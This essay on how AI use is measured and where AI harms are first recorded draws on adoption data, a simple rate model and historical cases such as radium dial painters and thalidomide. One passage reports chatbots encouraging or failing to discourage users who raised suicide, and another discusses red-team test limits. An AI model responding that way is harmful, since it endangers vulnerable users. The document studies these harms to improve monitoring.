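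Misra and colleagues took the 15 economies with the lowest internet access among those with good enough data, and estimated that 23% of internet users there used AI, slightly more than the 20% average elsewhere. They conclude that people in those countries want AI but can't get online. The conclusion is plausible, but the estimate may be too high. To prevent improbably low results, Microsoft rescales computer ownership so that it never falls below 0.1, which raises the estimated number of AI users in countries with very few computers. Dividing that number by a small online population magnifies any error. The same division implies that 55% of internet users in Burundi were using AI, though Burundi was not one of the 15 and has only a regional average.

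Language is another possible explanation. Twelve of the fifteen economies where the rate grew fastest between June 2025 and March 2026 were in Asia, led by South Korea (43%), Thailand (36%) and Japan (34%). Microsoft attributes much of this to AI models' better performance in Asian languages. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 50% in Japanese and 70% in English on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A year and a half later, GPT-4o scored 80% in Japanese and 89% in English. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. South Korea's rate rose by about five points in the second half of 2025, after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean.

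The timing fits for Korea and Japan, but the wider pattern is less convincing. Microsoft relies on a translated version of the test that covers 14 languages. Korean and Japanese are among them, but Thai, Mongolian, Lao, Turkish and Vietnamese are not, although those languages belong to some of the fastest-growing countries. Meanwhile models also improved across a set that includes Hindi, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba, and no country where people mainly speak those languages made the list of fifteen. Better language support may be necessary for fast growth without being enough to cause it. (Whether a model that passes exams in a language is also safe in it is a separate matter.)

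The order of countries can change quickly. In mid-2025 South Korea, at 25.9%, was just behind the United States. A year later it had reached 40.6% and ranked 12th, nine places ahead of the United States. A list of early adopters from 2025 is therefore a poor guide to which countries use AI most in 2026, except at the very top.

### Firms that have AI

Official surveys ask a representative sample of firms whether they use AI. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The OECD, which combines surveys from its member countries, also found a rate of about 20% for 2025.

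AI use varies widely by firm size and industry. In Eurostat's survey, 55% of large firms (those with 250 or more employees) used AI, compared with 30% of medium-sized firms and 17% of small ones. More than 60% of firms in information and communication used AI, as did about 40% in professional, scientific and technical services, far more than in construction or transport. Mansfield reported much the same pattern for earlier innovations.

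But as with countries, the number of users depends on the size of each group as well as its adoption rate. Roughly 83 of every 100 EU firms in the survey's scope are small, 14 are medium-sized and 3 are large. At those adoption rates, 20 of the 100 use AI, and about 14 of the 20 are small, even though a large firm is three times as likely to use AI as a small one. A firm that uses AI therefore probably has no specialist to check what the system does.

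Estimates of AI use among firms can depend almost as much on the survey's wording as on the firms themselves. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey used to ask whether a business had used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks, and just under 10% said yes in the autumn of 2025. When the bureau asked about any business function instead, the share rose to roughly 17%. Misra and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which 78% of companies used AI in at least one business function. A single trial in a marketing department is enough to count a company as a user, and McKinsey's respondents probably work for larger companies than the average firm in an official sample.

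Countries can also rank differently in surveys of firms than in estimates of individual use. In Microsoft's data for early 2026, 31.2% of working-age people in Denmark and 31.0% in Poland used AI. In Eurostat's 2025 survey, 42% of Danish firms used it, compared with about 8% of Polish firms. Microsoft's adjustments could explain some of this difference, and many Poles may use chatbots at home, or at work without their employers knowing.

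| Source | What it measures | Recent result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Estimated share of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI | 18.8% worldwide, second quarter of 2026 | Depth of use; much phone use; good data for China, Russia, Iran and many small or poor countries |
| Anthropic | Share of Claude use divided by share of working-age people | Top 20 countries have 48% of per-capita use, February 2026 | Every other AI system; how many people are behind the conversations |
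| World Bank | Visits to AI websites | Middle-income countries have over half of traffic, March 2024 | People who are offline; use inside other apps |
| OpenAI | Messages from consumer ChatGPT accounts | Fastest growth in the poorest countries, May 2025 | Business accounts; every other AI system |
| Eurostat | Share of firms with ten or more employees that use AI | 20% in the EU, 2025 | The smallest firms; depth of use |
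| US Census Bureau | Share of businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | Roughly 17%, late 2025 | Depth of use; a consistent trend, because the question changed |
| OECD | Share of firms that use AI, from national surveys | About 20%, 2025 | Depth of use; differences between national questions |

### Firms that delegate work to it

A firm would answer yes in the Census survey whether its staff only consult AI or it has delegated work to AI. An accountancy firm might let its staff ask a chatbot about tax law, with a person reading every answer before anything happens. Another firm might delegate work to software that reads incoming invoices, has an AI system decide which to pay, and pays them. An error there can cost money before anyone sees it.

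Anthropic's data give some idea of how delegation is growing. Businesses can connect Claude to their own software through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to the model without anyone typing them. Anthropic finds that API users are far more likely than chat users to give Claude a whole task with little back-and-forth. Customer service is a common example. Between November 2025 and February 2026, sales outreach (such as researching potential customers and drafting emails) and automated trading and market monitoring (including proposing specific investments) each at least doubled their share of API traffic.

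Automation's share of API traffic, however, fell sharply over the same three months. Coding work was moving into the API, and Anthropic's coding agent splits each job into many small requests, so the fall may partly reflect a change in what counts as a task. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced a separate measure of how much autonomy people give Claude. On the chat service, this measure rose slightly between November and February. The company's next edition, from June 2026, separates ordinary chats, API use, and chats in Cowork, its product for longer office tasks. For that edition, Anthropic (2026) also surveyed users about how AI is changing their work, which can't be learned from conversation records alone.

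The clearest growth is in software. Programmers use pull requests to propose changes to projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site owned by Microsoft. According to Microsoft, AI agents were involved in 83,000 merged pull requests in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, a 28-fold increase in ten months. Over roughly the same period, the number of working-age people using AI worldwide grew by less than a fifth. AI use within an industry can therefore deepen much faster than the number of users grows, and a survey that records only whether a firm uses AI would miss that change.

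Spending data support the same conclusion, though the evidence is weaker. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that in the quarter to September 2026, the number of customers paying for Microsoft's Copilot assistant by usage grew by more than 75%, and use of credits for agent features on GitHub more than doubled. These are the seller's own growth rates, given without starting numbers, and usage-based billing will grow when a company changes how it bills, even if its customers do nothing new.

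These figures count requests, code changes and credits, so they don't show what share of firms delegate. A few thousand firms with large automated systems could account for most of the activity. Software companies are the most likely to delegate early, because coding accounts for most of the growth and they have the staff to connect an AI system to the rest of their systems. But a small online shop with no programmer can buy an automated customer-service agent from one of those companies and start delegating the same day. Official surveys would record that shop the same way as one that uses a chatbot to write its newsletter.

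## How exposure, hazard and detection decide where the first case appears

Adoption figures cover only part of what decides where a harm surfaces. Multiplying a group's exposure by its hazard rate and detection probability gives the rate at which it records harms:

recorded harms per month = users × use per user × hazard rate × detection probability

The first two terms give the group's exposure, and the first three give the harms that happen, recorded or not. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts failures in much the same way, multiplying the number of queries by the chance that any given query fails.

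A rise in recorded cases can come from changes in exposure, hazard or detection. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these for conversations in which American users raised suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports, held two individual cases for 2024 and six for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that conversations on the subject tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, while the share with a bad response fell from about 60% to 33%. Harmful conversations therefore rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, a smaller increase than in the database. These figures are rough because they apply OpenAI's data to every chatbot, and most such conversations would never count as an incident. But they suggest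 that chatbots became safer per conversation even as harmful conversations and recorded cases both increased.

### Where the first harm falls and where the first record comes from

Suppose two groups use the same AI system. Group A uses it more, has better safeguards and notices more of what goes wrong.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 20 million |
| Hours per user per month | 20 | 5 |
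| Total hours per month | 200 million | 100 million |
| Harms per 100 million hours | 1 | 3 |
| Harms per month | 2 | 3 |
| Detection probability | 50% | 5% |
| Recorded harms per month | 1 | 0.15 |

If harms happen independently and at a steady average rate, then at any moment the odds that the next one falls in A or in B are 2 to 3. A quiet spell doesn't change those odds, because it doesn't make a harm "due" in either group. So the chance that the first harm falls in B is 3/(2 + 3), or 60%. In general:

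chance that the first case comes from A = A's rate / sum of all groups' rates

expected wait for the first case = 1 / sum of all groups' rates

The first harm occurs after a fifth of a month on average, or about six days. *Recorded* harms occur at a rate of 1 a month in A and 0.15 a month in B, so the probability that the first one comes from A is 1/1.15, about 87%, and it occurs after an average of 26 days. By then, B has had an average of about 2.5 unrecorded harms and A has had 0.9.

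In about half of all cases, the first harm falls in B and the first record comes from A.

### Changing one number at a time

| What changes | First harm falls in A | First record comes from A | Average wait for first record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 87% | 26 days |
| People in B use AI 20 hours a month | 14% | 63% | 19 days |
| B's hazard rate falls to A's level | 67% | 95% | 29 days |
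| B's hazard rate rises to ten times A's | 17% | 67% | 20 days |
| B detects 50% of its harms | 40% | 40% | 12 days |
| A detects only 5% of its harms | 40% | 40% | 4 months |

A has twice B's hours of use, so when their hazard rates are equal, A gets two thirds of first harms. The first harm is more likely to occur in B when weaker safeguards make B's hazard rate more than twice A's, because the difference in hazard then outweighs the difference in use. Detection doesn't affect where harm starts, but it does affect where harm is first recorded. In this example, the first record is more likely to come from A, because A's tenfold advantage in detection outweighs B's 3-to-2 lead in harms.

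The last two rows give the same odds but very different waits for the first record. It comes in 12 days if B's detection improves to A's level, but takes four months if A's detection falls to B's level, and by then about 20 people have been harmed.

Detection can be very poor even for events as visible as car crashes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared self-driving car cases in the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing such cars. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the regulator had up to 22 collisions, and the two counts were only weakly correlated (0.12). Part of the difference is that companies must report minor collisions, which journalists have little reason to cover.

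### Head starts, delays and doses

A head start makes a group more likely to have the first harm, but it matters less the rarer the harm is. In the example, both groups start on the same day. If A started three years earlier, it would have 72 harms on average before B had any users, so the first harm would almost certainly occur in A. If the harm were a hundred times rarer in both groups, A would average only 0.72 harms in those three years and have a 49% chance of having none. The overall probability that the first harm occurs in B would then be 29%. If the harm were a thousand times rarer than in the example, that probability would be 56%, almost as high as if A had no head start.

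When use is growing, an early record is less informative than its length suggests. If use doubles every year, half of all the use so far happened in the last twelve months. Microsoft's figures for May 2025 to March 2026 suggest that use of the AI agents that propose code changes on GitHub doubled about every two months. At that pace, most of the experience with them is very recent.

Growth in AI use also makes trends in recorded cases harder to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that AI use is rising substantially faster than recorded incidents. This could mean that AI is causing less harm per use, or that people are recording a smaller share of the harm. The study's incident index mixes actual harms with thwarted misuse and lawsuits, so it can't show which is true.

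Some harms take years to show. A student who has a chatbot write every essay may not discover that she can't write a report until her first job. If such a harm takes three years to appear and use doubles every year, the cases appearing now date from when use was one eighth of today's level. Reporting can add more delay. Abraham and colleagues found an average of 170 days between a self-driving incident and its report, but a median of one day for deepfake incidents since 2021. If a group's reports arrive slowly, it may not have the first record of a harm even if the harm occurred and was detected there first.

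Other harms occur only above a certain dose. Total hours are then the wrong measure of exposure, because ten people using a chatbot for one hour each don't face the same risk as one person using it for ten. Suppose a harm affects only people who use a chatbot for more than 40 hours a month, and use within each group follows an exponential distribution, with many light users and a few heavy ones. Group A would have about 1.35 million people above the threshold, while Group B, with twice as many users, would have fewer than 7,000. Real use may well be more unequal than that, which would narrow the gap, but a high threshold still makes the harm much more likely in the group with more hours per user.

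Conversations about suicide may have a threshold of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues note that people who died had often confided in chatbots over thousands of messages, and that models can respond worse as a conversation gets longer, although this is much less true of later models.

### What a quiet start can rule out

When early adopters report no harm at all, the *rule of three* gives a limit on how common the harm could still be. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of causing harm, the chance that all of them pass without harm is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

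(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a drug harms none of 1,500 patients, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500, because a higher rate would have harmed at least one of them more than 95% of the time. A period with no cases therefore rules out, at that confidence level, any rate that would be expected to produce about three or more.

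*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to safety tests of AI models. AdvBench, a widely used test, has 520 prompts, so a model that passes them all could still fail on about 1 in 174 similar prompts. Kaur also calculates how well a clean result distinguishes a model from one that fails half as often. If the failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, the safer model is about 14 times as likely to pass all 520 prompts. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, so a clean result barely helps tell the two models apart.

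A group that detects harms poorly needs a longer period without a recorded harm before it can conclude that harm is rare. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before interpreting a count of zero. To rule out a rate above one harm per 100 million hours, a group that notices every harm needs 300 million hours with none recorded. Group A notices half of its harms, so it needs 600 million hours, which takes three months. Group B notices one in twenty, so it needs 6 billion hours, which takes five years.

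When harms are as rare as road deaths, judging the risk takes a lot of exposure, even with good detection. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, estimates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers, who were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The minimum is 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour about 12.5 years. Estimating the driverless cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

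Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Its taxis have had serious crashes, so the rule of three doesn't apply to serious crashes, but there is enough data to compare rates directly. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. That is strong evidence that the taxis have serious crashes less often than human drivers. Deaths alone are much harder to judge, because only about three would be expected over that distance at the national rate from 2013, and the difference between one death and four could easily be luck.

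The bound also applies only to people and conditions like those in the trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug researchers can calculate it separately for each age group and sex. If only 1% of 300 million quiet hours came from people like those in group B, the upper bound for B would be a hundred times higher than the overall one. (Researchers can sometimes adjust early results for a different population, but they need some data on people like those in it.)

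A small test can reveal more if it measures how close a model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a dangerous answer, even when the model nearly always refused. They used the ten highest probabilities to fit a line for how the highest risks grow with the number of prompts, then extended it to larger numbers. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that later prompts resemble the tested ones, but new adopters may ask quite different things.

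### When one fault reaches everyone

So far we have assumed that harms in one group are independent of those in the other, but groups that use the same model can fail together. Suppose A adopts a chatbot in 2023 and B adopts it in 2026. B can learn from A's three years of experience. But if the company replaces the underlying model for everyone at once in 2027, B gets no warning of any new faults. The formula still predicts how many people will be harmed in each group, but which group is harmed first may depend on where it is daytime when the model is replaced.

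Faults of this kind matter most when other harms are rare. If A has a harm of its own every 50 months on average, B has one about every 33 months, and a faulty update harms people in both every 20 months, a faulty update will cause half of all first harms.

Something similar has already happened with cloud computing. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* reports that in June 2025 Google Cloud issued a policy update that contained blank fields. The update spread worldwide within seconds and triggered a software defect, and many services returned errors for about three hours. Cloudflare, a separate company, lost several of its own services for almost two and a half hours because one of them relied on storage that failed during the Google outage. A customer who had bought from both companies for safety could have lost service from both at once.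 These outages were obvious, but a model update that made medical advice slightly worse would spread just as widely and could go unnoticed for months.

Companies can restore some of the warning time by releasing an update to a few users first. Releasing it to 1% of the users in A and B would give about 3 million hours of use in a month. That should catch a fault that harms someone once every 100,000 hours, even with poor detection. It would almost certainly miss a fault that harms someone once every 100 million hours, because there is only a 3% chance that even one case would occur in that month.

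Different models can also share faults. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models in which pairs of models gave the same answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Later adopters who pick another company's model may therefore get some of the same errors, although they might not get them on the same day.

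A shared system makes it easier to stop a harm once somebody has found it. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber suspended all its self-driving operations. By contrast, Abraham and colleagues point out that anonymous users had copied deepfake tools thousands of times before any authority could act, and nobody can withdraw those copies.

### When somebody chooses the victims

The formula measures exposure by how much people use AI, which works poorly for misuse because the victims may not use AI at all. Exposure to misuse depends on how often attackers try and whom they can reach. Attackers don't publish that information, and failed attempts mostly go unreported. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not tell whether either was becoming more or less harmful per exposure. They could tell for voice-clone fraud, but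 only with a weak measure of who was exposed.

Attackers also respond to what they find. A scammer who succeeds in one town is likely to call the neighbours next, so one case makes another there more likely. If a bank in that town starts checking suspicious transfers, the scammer may move to a town whose bank doesn't. Better detection then changes where the harm happens as well as where people record it. In the example of A and B, it could change only where people recorded the harm.

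The rule of three is also unreliable for misuse, because attempts are not independent trials. Once one person posts a working trick online, thousands of others can use it the same day. And a million hours without an attempt are no evidence that a system would resist one.

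## Past hazards first found in heavily exposed workers and first-launch countries

A small group can produce the first recorded case of a harm if its exposure is high enough. Long before AI, that group was often factory workers, who breathed or swallowed far more of a new substance than customers did. With medicines, it was sometimes the people of a country where a drug went on sale years earlier than elsewhere.

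### Why so many hazards turned up at work

In 1775 the surgeon Percivall Pott reported that soot was causing scrotal cancer in English chimney sweeps. According to *Identifying occupational carcinogens* (Loomis, Guha and colleagues, 2018), most of the causes of cancer recognised in the 19th century and the first half of the 20th, apart from smoking, were also discovered through cancers in workers. The paper reviews the 120 agents that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) had by then classed as definitely carcinogenic to humans. For 63 of them, IARC had strong evidence of cancer in people and signs of exposure at work. Studies of workers had supplied at least part of the evidence of cancer for 59 of those 63.

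Twelve of the 59 are whole trades or processes, such as painting, where researchers found extra cancers but could not identify the substance responsible. The other 47 are specific substances, mixtures or types of radiation. A similar list from 2004 had 28. These counts reflect how heavily the science relied on workers, but they don't measure how often a worker was the first person to fall ill.

Higher doses are the most obvious reason that hazards are first found in workers. Workers generally fall ill from a toxic substance more often and more severely than the public, and sooner after it comes into use. Philip Landrigan, a specialist in occupational medicine, made this point in a 1997 note to *Angiosarcoma of the Liver Among Polyvinyl Chloride Workers* (1974), published by CDC, the main US public-health agency. Most tumours appear 12 to 25 years after the first exposure, and they tend to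 appear sooner at higher doses, according to *Epidemiology of Occupational Cancer* (Bang, 1996).

Cases are also easier to connect when they occur in one workplace, because the employer knows who worked in which room and since when, and one doctor may see all the patients. Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, was once also a propellant in hair spray. A customer who became ill from it would have gone to her own doctor, who would have seen only one case and had no particular reason to ask about hair spray.

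### The dial painters

From 1917 a company in Orange, New Jersey, employed up to 250 young women to paint watch and instrument dials with luminous radium paint. They drew the brush between their lips to give it a fine point, swallowing a little paint each time. *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters* (Coursey, 2022) describes how Grace Fryer did this for three years and then left for another job. In 1924 she saw a dentist, Theodor Blum, about severe trouble with her teeth and a wasting jaw. Blum had never seen anything like it and immediately suspected the paint.

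Scientists already knew that radium could injure people from outside the body. A former head of the radium section at the US Bureau of Standards, which tested almost all the radium sold in the country, had burned his hands. In 1922 government doctors began an 18-month study of the section's staff, testing their blood and fixing X-ray film to their bodies to see where the radiation fell. The doctors did not realise that the body would treat swallowed radium like calcium and store it in bone. Although the staff were among the most closely watched radium workers in America, they didn't put radium in their mouths, so studying them was unlikely to reveal what was killing the dial painters.

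The county medical examiner, Harrison Martland, found the evidence in 1925. He detected radium in the organs of the company's chemist, who had just died, and then tested the breath of a sick dial painter, Sarah Maillefer, for the radioactive gas that radium gives off. She died within days. The company still disputed the link, and in April 1928 its experts examined Fryer and four other women who were suing and found no radium. Elizabeth Hughes, a physicist who had worked for both the Bureau and the company, had the same women breathe over a screen that sparkles when radiation hits it, and it sparkled for all five. The women settled with the company that June.

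By then the painters had mostly stopped pointing brushes with their lips, but the work was still unsafe. A government survey in 1929 and 1930 found up to 3.5 micrograms of radium in the bodies of people who had started in 1927 or later. In 1941 a federal committee set the limit at 0.1 micrograms, which its members chose as a level they would accept for their own wives and daughters.

These events also slowly brought some protection to the wider public. Many people thought small doses of radium were good for them, and the American Medical Association had approved its internal use in 1914. It withdrew that approval in 1932, eight years after Fryer's visit to the dentist. The 1941 limit then became a basis for protecting the people who made plutonium for the first atomic bombs, so the dial painters' injuries helped to protect workers from a substance that did not exist when they were painting.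 But in 1970 Loutit, in *Malignancy from Radium*, still complained that radiation limits relied heavily on "rather inadequate human experience" of radium.

### Four cases of a very rare cancer

At a B.F. Goodrich plant near Louisville, Kentucky, about 270 people worked in the section that turned vinyl chloride into the plastic PVC. Between September 1967 and December 1973, doctors diagnosed four men there with angiosarcoma of the liver. The CDC estimated that only about 25 Americans a year got this cancer, out of a population of about 210 million. At that rate, a group of 270 would have one case about every 30,000 years. More than 270 people had worked in the section since it opened in 1938, but no plausible amount of turnover would explain four cases in six years.

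The disease's rarity made the cases easier to notice, whereas four extra heart attacks among the same men would probably have gone unnoticed. The doctors could still easily have missed the pattern, because two of the men had a diagnosis of cirrhosis until their autopsies. The plant's physician, John Creech, and the company's medical director saw the connection because they took careful histories and found that the men had all worked in the same department.

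Some companies had reason to expect the deaths. *Vinyl chloride*, by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues, recounts that the Italian scientist Cesare Maltoni had found cancers in animals that breathed the gas at 250 parts per million (ppm), half the American workplace limit. European and American manufacturers knew this by November 1972 but had agreed to keep it secret, and industry representatives did not mention it when they met US government scientists in July 1973. Goodrich told the government about the deaths on 22 January 1974. Later that year the government cut the workplace limit from 500 ppm to 1 ppm.

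The public benefited unusually quickly. Regulators suspended the use of vinyl chloride in pesticide sprays in 1974 and banned it from consumer aerosols in 1978. They had already suspended approval of PVC bottles for alcoholic drinks in May 1973, before anyone outside the industry knew about the deaths in Louisville. Manufacturers had warned that costs could reach $90 billion, but a later analysis put the cost of meeting the new limit at $278 million.

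The warning came too late for workers who had already breathed vinyl chloride for years. By October 1993, an international register had recorded 173 deaths from this cancer among people exposed to the gas (Falk and Steenland, *Vinyl Chloride and Polyvinyl Chloride*, 1998). In an earlier set of 64 cases, the median time from first exposure to diagnosis was 21 years.

### A conversation over lunch

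In the third case, workers noticed the problem themselves, without a rare disease or an observant doctor to alert them. In 1977, workers who mixed pesticides at a factory in Lathrop, California, told each other over lunch that they were worried about not having children. Their union arranged sperm counts for seven of them, and all the counts were zero or very low.

Whorton, Krauss and colleagues (1977), in *Infertility in Male Pesticide Workers*, then examined everyone in the department. Of the 25 men who had not had a vasectomy, 14 had few sperm or none. The men with the lowest counts had all worked there for at least three years, while those with normal counts had worked there for no more than three months. The suspected cause was DBCP, a pesticide that kills soil worms. Infertility is common and people rarely discuss it, so if the same men had worked on scattered farms, each might have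 kept thinking the problem was his alone.

DBCP's harm also appeared first in animals. Bingham and Monforton show in *The pesticide DBCP and male infertility* that its manufacturers, Shell and Dow, knew by 1958 that it damaged rats' testes. Company scientists published the results in 1961, but the label told users only to avoid breathing the vapour, and nobody checked the workers' fertility.

Once the workers had compared notes, American regulators acted within months. They set an emergency workplace limit and suspended distribution of the pesticide DBCP that September, and in 1979 they banned it for every crop except Hawaiian pineapples. But banana growers in Central America sprayed it until at least 1985, from containers whose English labels did not mention sterility. When Dow tried to stop shipments, the fruit company Standard Fruit threatened to sue for breach of contract, and Dow resumed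 sales after Standard Fruit agreed to cover any injury claims. In 1997, 26,000 plantation workers, many in Latin America, shared a settlement worth about $1,500 each. Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that five of the Lathrop workers who went to trial had won $4.9 million between them.

The discovery didn't fully protect the American public either, because ending the use of DBCP couldn't remove what had already soaked into the groundwater. More than 20 years after the ban, the tap water of over four million Californians still contained more DBCP than health guidelines allowed.

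### When exposed workers look healthier than everyone else

After the Louisville deaths, the plastics industry commissioned a study of deaths among vinyl chloride workers. It found that their death rate was only 75% of the rate for American men of similar ages. This seemed reassuring, but people who are too ill to work don't get factory jobs, and workers who become ill often leave. Soffritti and colleagues explain that because of this *healthy worker effect*, a workforce with no special hazard should have a death rate around 75 to 80% of the general population's.

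Suppose 100 men in the general population would die over some period, and 75 would die in an equally large group of healthy workers. If a chemical at work raises the workers' death rate by a fifth, 90 of them die. The chemical has killed 15 people, but the workers' death rate is still 10% lower than the general population's.

The industry's study also included many people who had started work only a year or two before, too recently to develop a cancer that takes decades. Government scientists complained that it had left out about three quarters of those with the longest exposure. When the epidemiologist Joseph Wagoner counted only people with more than 15 years' exposure, he found 57% more cancer deaths than expected.

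Comparing workers with other workers removes much of the problem. In the DBCP study, the men with normal and abnormal sperm counts came from the same department, so a difference between factory workers and the public could not explain the result. Early adopters of AI may also need to be compared with one another. If they are more skilled than average, they could have fewer accidents than other people even if AI caused some of them.

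### From a high dose to a low one

After a hazard is found in workers, someone has to estimate its effect on everyone else, and results from workers at a high dose can fit very different estimates equally well. Suppose 1,000 workers each receive a dose of 100 units and 50 of them (5%) get cancer as a result, while a million members of the public receive one unit each. If risk is proportional to dose, 500 members of the public (0.05%) will get cancer, ten times as many as in the factory. If risk rises with the square of the dose, five will. If there is a safe threshold above one unit, none will.

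Bang concludes that no study of people has established a safe threshold for a carcinogen with certainty. For vinyl chloride, Falk and Steenland find the risk of angiosarcoma concentrated among workers with at least a year's exposure above 50 ppm, but they cannot exclude some risk at lower exposures. They point to a precedent in Thorotrast, a radioactive liquid that doctors once injected to make X-ray pictures clearer, which causes the same cancer. The first reported cases involved large doses and short delays before the cancer appeared, and a larger number followed later among patients who had received smaller doses. The early cases alone would therefore have led doctors to underestimate how many people Thorotrast would harm.

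The mistake with DBCP was to assume that a dose below the lowest one tested must be safe. Rats that breathed 5 ppm had testes 18.6% lighter than normal, but the difference was not statistically significant. Company scientists recommended a limit of 1 ppm for workers. The air in the Lathrop department measured about 0.4 ppm, although the men probably absorbed more of the chemical through their skin.

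### Thalidomide and the countries that had it first

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as an over-the-counter sedative in October 1957. Many women took it for morning sickness. It damaged about 10,000 children worldwide, roughly half of them in West Germany. Many had hands or feet growing almost directly from the trunk.

The earliest known case came before thalidomide's launch. A Grünenthal employee had brought home samples of the drug, and on Christmas Day 1956 his wife gave birth to a baby without ears. Nobody linked the birth defect to the drug until years later.

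Some heavy users of thalidomide, who took it for months, developed nerve damage that caused numbness and pain in their hands and feet. At the end of 1960, a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, described four such patients in the *British Medical Journal*. But even one tablet could harm an unborn child if the mother took it during a period of about two weeks in early pregnancy. The total amount taken was therefore a good measure of exposure for nerve damage but a poor one for birth defects.

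As with the workers, doctors recognised the harm after seeing several cases of something very unusual. William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, suspected thalidomide by mid-1961 after delivering several affected babies. In Hamburg, the paediatrician Widukind Lenz questioned mothers about what they had taken and warned Grünenthal that November. Within two weeks, after a newspaper reported Lenz's suspicions, the company withdrew the drug in West Germany, where it had been on sale for four years.

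An American company applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the safety data were poor and kept asking for more. After reading Florence's letter, she asked about nerve damage too. She had no evidence of birth defects at first, but the drug was still waiting for approval when news of them came from Germany. The report of nerve damage in Britain had therefore helped protect American babies from an unrelated harm. Some Americans still took the drug, because the company had already given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for trials. About 17 affected children were born in the United States, some to mothers who had got the drug abroad.

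Adopting a product later helps only if someone acts on the warnings from earlier adopters, and other countries were slower to act on the warning about thalidomide. Canada, where sales had started only in 1961, left the drug on the market until March 1962, and Japan left it on the market until that September.

### Does a later launch make a drug safer?

Thalidomide led Congress to demand more evidence from drug companies, and new medicines began to reach Americans years after they reached Europeans. Critics called this delay the "drug lag". The pharmacologist William Wardell, who popularised the term in the 1970s, argued that Americans were losing more by waiting for good drugs than they gained by avoiding bad ones.

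In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews, and the U.S. drug lag largely disappeared. Mary Olson's *Eliminating the U.S. Drug Lag* (2013) found that drugs launched in the United States with little or no earlier use abroad later had more U.S. reports of serious adverse reactions than drugs that other countries had used first.

Earlier use abroad could produce that result in two ways. Some dangerous drugs never arrive because another country has already found the problem, and others arrive with better instructions about doses and about which patients should avoid them. But companies choose where to launch, so the drugs they launch first in America may differ from the rest. Review speed may also explain part of the result, since it changed during the same period as launch order, and Olson had found in 2008 that drugs with faster reviews had more reports of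 serious reactions. Reports are also an imperfect measure, because doctors may be more alert to problems with a drug that nobody has used before.

Countries that did not adopt a drug first avoided its harms in some cases but not in others. British doctors prescribed practolol, a heart drug, for about four years before recognising that it could seriously damage the eyes, and the United States had not approved it. Benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug from the American company Eli Lilly, went on sale in Britain in 1980 and in the United States in 1982. Lilly knew of deaths abroad before the American launch but had not reported them to the FDA, so, as with vinyl chloride, a warning existed but the people who needed it did not have it. Lilly withdrew the drug in August 1982, a few months after the American launch, and pleaded guilty in 1985 to not reporting the deaths.

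Delaying a launch can also move harm from one country to another without reducing the total. Suppose a drug kills one user in 20,000, and doctors recognise the problem after 20 deaths. Two countries would each have 200,000 new users a year. If one launches alone, it reaches 20 deaths in two years, and the other has none. If both launch together, they reach 20 deaths in one year, with ten in each. The country that waits therefore avoids ten deaths, but the other has ten more.

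Waiting does reduce the total if the harm takes time to appear. If each death comes a year after the person takes the drug, more people start taking it during that year. By the time 20 people had died, a single country would have had 600,000 users, and ten more of them would die over the following year, for a total of 30 deaths. Two countries launching together would have had 800,000 users by then, and 20 more would die, for a total of 40. The longer the delay before a harm appears, the more lives a staggered launch can save. This assumes that patients in the second country can wait for the drug's benefits, that the first country's doctors watch for harm as closely as doctors elsewhere, and that the second country hears about what they find.

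### The hazards that this history leaves out

These cases are known only because someone discovered the hazards. Nobody can count the hazards that were missed, so the cases provide little evidence of what share of all hazards is found early.

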